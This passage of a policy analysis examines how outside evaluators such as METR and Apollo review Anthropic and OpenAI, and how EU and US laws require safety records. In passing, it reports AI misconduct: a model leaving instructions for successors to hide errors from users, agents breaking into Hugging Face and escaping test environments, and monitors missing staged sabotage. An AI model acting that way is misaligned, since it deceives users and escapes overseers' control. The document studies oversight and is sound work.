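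McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The analysis could show whether Anthropic now believes it has crossed the threshold. It would be less useful as a check on METR, because Anthropic would again decide which internal evidence to disclose.

### The terms for an embedded team

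Anthropic announced a separate arrangement on 15 October, while the November assessment was still going on. Six METR employees became embedded evaluators, with company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

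Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in negotiating with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the resulting agreement, under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

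These terms are much stricter on Anthropic than those for the November report.

| | Four-company pilot | November assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal models and non-public information | Internal data, documents and about 15 interviews | Internal systems, at a level close to an employee's |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories |
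| What METR may disclose about redactions | Those it considers highly relevant to its conclusions | That they occurred, and whether findings depend on them | Their nature, and whether it thinks them justified |
| Control over publication | No approval right, but each company could withdraw silently | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions | No veto over findings |

News accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. NDTV reports that these are off limits to METR's team, whereas UA.News lists them as examples of what Anthropic may ask METR to remove from its publications. The difference matters for a process review because an evaluator who can read a document but not quote it can still take it into account and warn readers that a conclusion depends on it. If the evaluator cannot read privileged documents,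 a company could in principle hide an embarrassing discussion by involving its lawyers.

The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers undergoing such assessments should allow private interviews with their staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and let them be open about redactions and limits on access. The November report follows this approach in one respect, because METR could disclose that its conclusions relied on missing evidence, though readers still could not see that evidence. The embedded team's right to argue about redactions goes further, since METR can tell readers when it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

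It is unclear whether the narrower redaction rights would have spared much of the November report from redaction. Estimates of algorithmic progress are not customer data or legal advice, and METR could probably discuss many of them without describing a model's architecture. But McCandlish feared that this sort of information would help competitors. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. The embedded team's first report on a commercially sensitive subject will test the new terms better than one on, for example, how staff report incidents.

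Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the third. First-tier evaluators conduct a narrow investigation and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The third tier gives METR employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

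Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. In both cases the reviewers work on site, but a bank cannot choose its regulator or decide how much power the inspectors have. Reuters quoted experts who were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI select the organisations that review them.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and Anthropic must approve the review before SecureBio can publish it. If Anthropic refuses, the public might never see any criticism in it. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. That prospect also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending the company.

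## OpenAI's outside assessors and the use of staff accounts

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four will work with internal models or data, but they have much less freedom to talk to OpenAI's staff or to publish what staff tell them. These limits on staff accounts matter most for process review, because an assessor can often check a test result by rerunning the test, but usually has to ask somebody to find out who objected to a launch and what came of the objection.

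### The four agreements

| Assessor | Task | Extent | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine safeguards | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Its findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
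| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | A team of researchers embedded at OpenAI | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo's task looks most like the review of a safety case. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will investigate "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the controls on either. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found something similar in its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

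OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims rest on searches that found nothing, so Apollo will have to judge how hard OpenAI looked. Apollo's access should help, because it includes the model's reasoning and rewards from training runs as well as code and data. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

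METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. The two organisations have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

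Goodfire's work is harder to count as outside review, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal at least suggests that the firm values its independence.

The agreements with the four assessors provide for several partial merits reviews but no review of OpenAI's compliance with its own safety practices and commitments. Checking compliance is an embedded evaluator's primary function, in thezvi's view.

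They also fall short of what researchers had recommended in September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious findings. It recommends that assessors cover the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls and permissions that limit them, and model alignment. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly standard while its pilot lasts. But no assessor focuses mainly on security controls and permissions, and Apollo and Transluce will leave after a fixed period.

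### Access to staff

The assessors have less contact with staff than Sam Altman suggested in September when he promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Anthropic gave METR's embedded team much broader access in October.

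The lack of Slack access seriously limits a process review, because OpenAI's staff have used Slack to raise safety concerns. During the summer, the researcher Mikita Balesni proposed in a Slack channel that AI companies avoid model designs whose reasoning people cannot read. The channel had about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist. An assessor who could search it would see when Balesni made the proposal and whether anybody replied.

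OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. OpenAI had some reason to begin narrowly. Reuters reported that AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need the same access as employees, but it accepted less access for the pilot, which it called an ambitious first step.

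### How an employee's account reaches the public

Apollo's agreement has a special rule for what its team learns from OpenAI employees. OpenAI lists the employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can suggest additions. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone not on the list approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may then publish what an employee says only if it establishes the point from other evidence or OpenAI supplies an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal but not the employee's account.

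In an invented example, an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that she staged 50 acts of sabotage before a launch and that OpenAI's monitoring system missed ten of them. She asked for a delay, and a vice-president overruled her two days before the launch. The safety case described the monitoring as adequate and did not mention her objection.

The employee's account covers both the monitoring system and a decision. Apollo could test the monitoring system itself by staging 50 acts of sabotage, and could publish the result without relying on her. No experiment can show that a vice-president overruled her, so Apollo would need an email, minutes or a dated comment on a draft, but its agreed access concentrates on models, training and monitoring. A colleague who remembered the same meeting would make her story more credible, but Apollo would again be relying on a conversation with an employee,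 which would probably be subject to the same rule.

The table shows what a reader of Apollo's report could learn in each case.

| What happens | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| Apollo repeats the test and gets the same result | The monitoring missed about a fifth of the attempts; nothing about the objection |
| Apollo finds a dated record of the decision | An engineer asked for a delay and a vice-president refused, though OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
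| OpenAI attests to the whole account | The same, on OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI attests only that staff discussed the monitoring before launch | A discussion took place; nothing about who lost the argument |
| OpenAI declines | OpenAI refused an attestation, and one of Apollo's conclusions is weaker as a result |
| The engineer is not on the list and keeps quiet | Nothing |

There is a reasonable case for some such rule. Employees can be wrong about their own company, as Anthropic's staff were when they gave METR an incorrect answer about how they had trained Claude Opus 4. An unhappy employee might also exaggerate. But giving OpenAI the right to see the claim before publication and reply to it would deal with both problems without letting the company keep the claim out of the report.

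A refusal to attest is poor evidence that an employee was right, because an honest company will always refuse to attest to a false statement. Suppose employees give 200 accounts, half of them accurate, and OpenAI attests to 25 of the accurate ones and none of the others. It then refuses 75 accurate accounts and 100 inaccurate ones, so only 43% of the refused accounts are accurate, compared with 50% of all the accounts. Refusals would be more informative if OpenAI had to say whether it disputed the claim or did not want to discuss it.

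OpenAI's lawyers also have a reason to refuse accurate claims. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that its culture put growth ahead of safety, as ITPro reports. A formal statement that a manager overruled a safety objection could help the state's case.

A request for an attestation could also expose the person who spoke. If four people attended the meeting at which the vice-president refused a delay, OpenAI could quickly guess which of them had talked to Apollo, and the engineer would have to consider that risk before saying anything. A dated record of her objection would protect her better, because Apollo, if it had access to OpenAI's store of such records, could find it without revealing that she had pointed to it.

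### How OpenAI edited earlier reports

Apollo's right to explain what is missing from its reports is an improvement on some of OpenAI's earlier terms. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before METR could publish them, as METR (2026) disclosed in the post. Readers could not know whether there had been a less flattering draft.

OpenAI gave outside assessors more access in August, after the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at its offices. Their report (METR, 2026) begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important, but they know that OpenAI did not secretly remove decisive evidence that the investigators wanted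 to publish.

Time may have limited the report more than redaction did. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. OpenAI's staff had disagreed about how much to show them. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to avoid showing the investigators intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, the company's main technical contact for the investigation, argued internally that they might not see enough.

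METR and Redwood had less freedom to report on a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, which they carried out between 21 July and 11 August. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI received a full 61-page report and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future.

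The two reports show how much a disclosure rule can matter even when the reviewers and the company are the same. OpenAI could remove information from both, but the investigators gave readers of the Hugging Face report an assurance about what is missing. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI cut anything or how important it was.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 8 October, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. All three had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them the week before. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor how models reason. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

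OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It added that it generally keeps employment matters private.

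Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI gave them a different explanation in person. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company blamed the way he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking anything and, in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), calls the stated reason "pretextual".

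Wang, whose account does not involve outside evaluators, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, gives the most detailed account of the investigation. It began after The Information reported on 1 September that a new technique had made OpenAI's model Astra more powerful but its thinking less visible. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but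 that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute with the published evidence. OpenAI has not said exactly which information the three mishandled, and may have good legal reasons for keeping quiet. The researchers' account of what OpenAI told them relies on their memories of conversations. The disappearing messages might have supported either side. As in the invented engineer's story, the central facts are things that people said to one another, and outsiders have no record of them to examine.

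An employee who thinks OpenAI may have fired Korbak for talking to METR has a reason to avoid Apollo, even if that belief is mistaken. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and OpenAI says that its researchers argue about safety every day and that many work productively with outside organisations. Apollo could learn more by asking the employees it meets, but OpenAI selected those employees.

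Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI should want this too, since a rule that named the permitted subjects and messaging apps would make a real breach easier to prove. Legal protection for people who report concerns may help some employees, but an engineer who only answers an assessor's questions may not think of herself as reporting anything.

The three also criticised the November agreements. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. According to thezvi, all three think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it does not want outsiders to find. They have a grievance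 against the company, but Korbak in particular knows from experience how an outside investigation at OpenAI works.

### OpenAI's own proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes letting each of several senior managers veto a training run, which would give internal critics more power than the November agreements give outside ones. According to press accounts, the paper recommends permanent records of what AI agents did, but no equivalent records of what the managers said to one another about the run.

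A veto lets a manager stop a run but does not necessarily leave a record of the objection. A manager who has serious doubts but decides not to use the veto gives the same approval as a manager with no doubts. The engineer in the example would not have a veto, and the managers who did would hear her objection only if someone passed it on. OpenAI could fix much of this by asking each manager to write down any remaining doubts before approving a run, and by attaching the objections of more junior staff in their own words.

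Such notes would also make Apollo's attestation rule less important. If Apollo could read a dated note of an objection and the reply to it, it could establish the facts independently, without an attestation. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to redact confidential details, but not simply because the note was embarrassing.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of run the September paper is about. OpenAI has agreed to let METR see versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and the records of its monitors. METR may find bad behaviour in these, but to learn whether the managers had missed it or had known about it and continued anyway, it would also need a record of their review, which the notes could provide.

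Transluce may get closer, because its access includes "safety case documentation". If the documentation contains objections and the answers to them, Transluce could compare the objections with the test results. If it contains only the finished argument, Transluce will be in much the same position as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, although with better data.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

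Outsiders already know a little about one decision in which test results seem to have changed OpenAI's plans. When the company dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the public learned the reason from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, who described the model's faults to the press.

Jain's explanation served much the same purpose as an attestation, since a company official stated a fact about an internal decision and outsiders had to take her word for it. It is plausible, because giving up a planned launch is expensive and OpenAI had little to gain by inventing faults in its own model. But it was also fairly easy for the company to tell, because it showed OpenAI acting cautiously, whereas an account of an overruled objection would show the opposite.

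This creates a selection problem like the one with red-team exercises. If OpenAI explains only the decisions in which a safety concern prevailed, the public cannot tell how often such concerns prevail. The public would learn more about the company's process from a list of every serious objection raised before each of the last ten launches, with its outcome, than from a detailed account of GPT-6.1 Astra.

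Apollo wrote in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little weight in decisions. The only planned work that directly addresses this is a second assessment by Transluce, which would last about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend it to include information on how evaluation results inform decisions to release models. That would be the closest any of the four agreements comes to a process review, but so far the two have announced only a shared intention.

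Its value will depend partly on the publication terms. Transluce is not allowed to publish results from its first assessment about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include a model that OpenAI tests and then decides not to release. If the same restriction applies in 2027, Transluce could publish results for released models but not for those OpenAI held back. Readers could not then compare the two groups, and that comparison is the most direct way to see whether bad results ever stop a launch.

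## What laws require developers to record, and who may see it

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI saw only what those companies chose to publish or agreed to show them. A regulator with legal powers does not need a company's consent. The European Union and some American states now require developers of the most capable models to keep or publish certain records of their safety work. The EU comes closest to requiring a process record, because a developer that follows its code of practice must explain how it decided to release a model. But neither the EU nor California nor New York clearly requires developers to keep earlier drafts of a safety case or their staff's objections to it.

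### The EU's AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to maintain technical documentation about each model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this includes details of how they developed the model. Developers must give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

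Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Developers must test these models, document attempts to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Neither article mentions disagreement among staff, so a developer could document every test but leave out staff arguments about what the results meant.

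The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity, beginning with requests for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. This could include an early draft, or an email in which an engineer opposed a launch, if it helped show whether the company had assessed the risks properly. However, each request must specify the information required, so the AI Office could miss a document it had no reason to suspect existed.

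The AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* page shows that the Commission can appoint independent experts for this work and request access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards. The power to evaluate models mainly serves a merits review, since the experts can run their own tests. The Commission can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

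Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to interview employees. The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers answer the Office's requests. An engineer who was overruled about a launch would therefore have no guaranteed chance to tell the Office about the disagreement.

Mondaq reports that the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. ChatGPT is one such system. The AI Office might therefore be able to question some of the same staff when it investigates a product, but only about the subject of that investigation.

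Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines also apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a company has a reason to check a reassuring claim before making it. A refusal may not lead to a quick fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can respond to silence with a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

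### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's requirements are general, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out more specific safety and security commitments for models with systemic risk. Developers may sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they may demonstrate compliance in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

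The main document is the Model Report, which a signatory writes for the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. It must contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable
- the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
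- the access and other resources that internal and external testers received

The third item would require DeepMind to explain how it made the decision, so the AI Office could ask what part the safety case had played. The reviewers of the safety case could not determine this from published documents. But DeepMind would write the explanation itself and would not have to name anyone who objected.

The last two items address much of the problem of selective reporting. A developer that ran ten relevant red-team exercises could not honestly report only three. An account of the testers' resources should also distinguish Developer A's month of testing from Developer B's afternoon. However, the Code requires test results, and a planned test that never ran has none. A company could therefore cancel a worrying test the day before it was due and leave it out of the report.

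Signatories must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If one transcript in ten contains a scoring error, five samples have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one error. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. Five samples are therefore a weak check, but the Office can start with them and ask for more.

A separate section of the Code requires signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment, and to show them to the AI Office on request. This is the nearest thing in the Code to a duty to keep a process record, but it is loosely worded. The Code does not define a key decision or specify how long signatories must keep these records, although they must keep descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years. Signatories do not have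 to keep the records in one place, as long as they can compile them when the AI Office asks.

A company could therefore leave its reasons scattered across emails and meeting notes. This saves work, but the AI Office would receive a file the company assembled after learning what the office wanted to know. In the census case, the government likewise chose which documents to include in its first administrative record.

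The Code states that information leading up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, and that companies should therefore record it beforehand. Information about an objection to a safety case can be lost in the same way, but the Code has no matching rule for objections.

### Outside evaluation and internal challenge under the Code

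Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must normally have independent outsiders test their models. According to the encyclopedia article of the same name, a company may skip this step if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must justify any exemption in the Model Report. If it uses an evaluator, it must explain why it chose that evaluator and include any available evaluation report, subject to confidentiality.

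These evaluators test whether the model is dangerous, so their work contributes to a merits review. The Code leaves most of the compliance review to the company. At least once every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if problems arise, a signatory must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must list any breaches and the reasons for them. But the rule on sending frameworks to the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to request the list of breaches.

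After release, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought if available and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company generally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. SecureBio has a weaker right to publish at Anthropic, because its review needs Anthropic's approval. But the Code's publication rule covers tests of models on the market, not reviews of a company's internal documents.

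The Code gives internal critics some independence. A company can satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's September proposal for training runs lacks this separation.

Samwald and colleagues also list "clear communication and challenge of decisions" as a sign of a healthy risk culture. They offer it as an example, so a company could argue that its culture was healthy without appointing anyone to attack its safety case. Developer B would probably not break the Code merely by having no red team for its safety case.

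### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on the 26th. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and it asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security.

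Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. On the second question, a process record listing each recommendation and the company's response would show whether outside criticism had changed anything.

In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to the German-language agency report *KI-Angriffe*. On 6 November the Commission sent the two American companies more specific questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents,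 but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office could check the answer about changes by comparing the risk assessments from before and after the incidents, if the companies had kept the earlier versions.

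KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received replies on 24 November. In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It is therefore not yet clear from the requests whether the Commission will demand internal drafts and messages, or what it will do if a company refuses.

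### American state laws

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it uses outside assessors.

By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. The public therefore learns what the company concluded about the risks, but not who disagreed with those conclusions.

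SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information from what it publishes, but the company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law gives no agency a routine right to read that information, although the attorney general could seek it in an investigation or a lawsuit. The attorney general can also ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

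New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same model. Developers must publish a framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record the tests behind their risk assessments in enough detail for an outsider to replicate them. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul largely replaced that text with California's approach.

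Neither state requires an outside audit under these laws. Both mainly test whether a company follows the framework it wrote for itself. If Developer B's framework allowed two engineers to write a safety case over a weekend, doing so would comply with the framework.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How much these reveal will depend on the standard auditors apply and the access they get. To judge safety as well as compliance, an auditor would need test results and enough expertise to question them. Either kind of audit could miss that safety claims were not properly challenged inside the company if the auditor did not interview staff or read drafts.

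Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to outside assurance. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers some protection from lawsuits. These bodies could have tested both safety and compliance, but they would have had to compete for customers who wanted certificates. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. That might have discouraged careless reviews like QinetiQ's, but the bill would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

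The federal FRONTIER Act is a bill, so it imposes no duty on developers unless Congress passes it.

### The White House Accord

Companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 promised to use an external auditor or evaluator. An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its rules, while an evaluator usually tests the model. If a company can choose either, it can choose whether an outsider reviews its compliance or its model.

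The clearest evidence of how much access the Accord requires is how OpenAI has applied it. If OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors satisfy the Accord, as thezvi finds plausible, a company can keep its promise without letting an assessor search staff messages or choose which employees to interview.

The Accord is voluntary, so it has no equivalent of the EU's fines for misleading answers. A company that refused an evaluator's request would risk embarrassment if the evaluator was free to disclose it. The terms of each private contract therefore matter more than the wording of the Accord.

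### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law, it may not retaliate against them for reporting this to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

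The engineer in the earlier example, who found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, would probably do the right kind of work to qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection, but she might not believe that the flaw posed a catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as Apollo or METR. If she answered an evaluator's questions and lost her job, she might have to rely on more general employment law.

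The RAISE Act has no comparable provision, although New York's general labour law protects some employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting tool for them. For Samwald and colleagues, another sign of a healthy risk culture is a policy of not retaliating against staff who give authorities information about systemic risks. A whistleblower's report could partly make up for the AI Office's lack of power to interview staff, because an employee could tell the office which document to request. But an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

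Legislators could close part of this gap by protecting staff who give truthful answers to any evaluator the company has admitted, but the company would then find it harder to discipline someone who did leak a secret during an interview. Written rules of the kind Korbak wants would help, but they could also discourage staff from mentioning any subject the rules did not name.

### Trade secrets and legal privilege

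The Code deals with trade secrets by giving different readers different versions of the Model Report. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It receives the report through a platform that the European Commission says protects confidentiality. The public receives a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Under this system, the AI Office could learn some of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report. A Model Report must contain information about material changes in the wider risks from AI, and the Code's examples include new architectures that greatly improve efficiency and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. Anthropic could give a regulator such evidence without revealing it to competitors. The public would still have to trust whoever reads the secret evidence, but a government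 agency, unlike METR, does not depend on Anthropic for future access. A collection of many companies' secrets would also attract spies.

Legal privilege is harder to deal with. Most American federal appeals courts hold that if a company voluntarily gives a privileged document to a government agency, it can no longer withhold that document from private opponents in court. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise against sharing a frank analysis of a safety objection with any agency, even one that promised to keep it secret.

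Congress lets banks share privileged material with their federal supervisors without losing the privilege against others. Legislators could extend the same rule to AI developers. People harmed by a model could not then use privileged documents that the regulator had read, and companies might send more of their safety discussions through lawyers. A narrower rule could require companies to record test results, objections and reasons for a release separately from any request for legal advice. Those records would generally not be privileged, so plaintiffs could demand them, which would again give engineers a reason to keep quiet.

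### Public-records laws

A company that gives documents to an American agency also has to consider freedom-of-information laws, which let journalists, competitors and others request government records. These laws usually exempt trade secrets, but the company has to rely on the agency and perhaps a court to apply the exemption correctly. This may discourage the company from sharing more than the law requires.

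SB 53 exempts its most sensitive documents from California's public-records law: incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and reports from protected employees. As a result, outsiders cannot check whether the state acted on a warning. If an official filed an alarming summary without reading it, a journalist could not find this out by requesting the document.

California partly makes up for this by requiring an annual public report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. An agency could go further and publish a log showing each document it received, when someone read it and whether the agency asked any questions. The log would reveal few technical secrets, but it would add work, and competitors might learn from it when a company was preparing a release.

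### Jurisdiction

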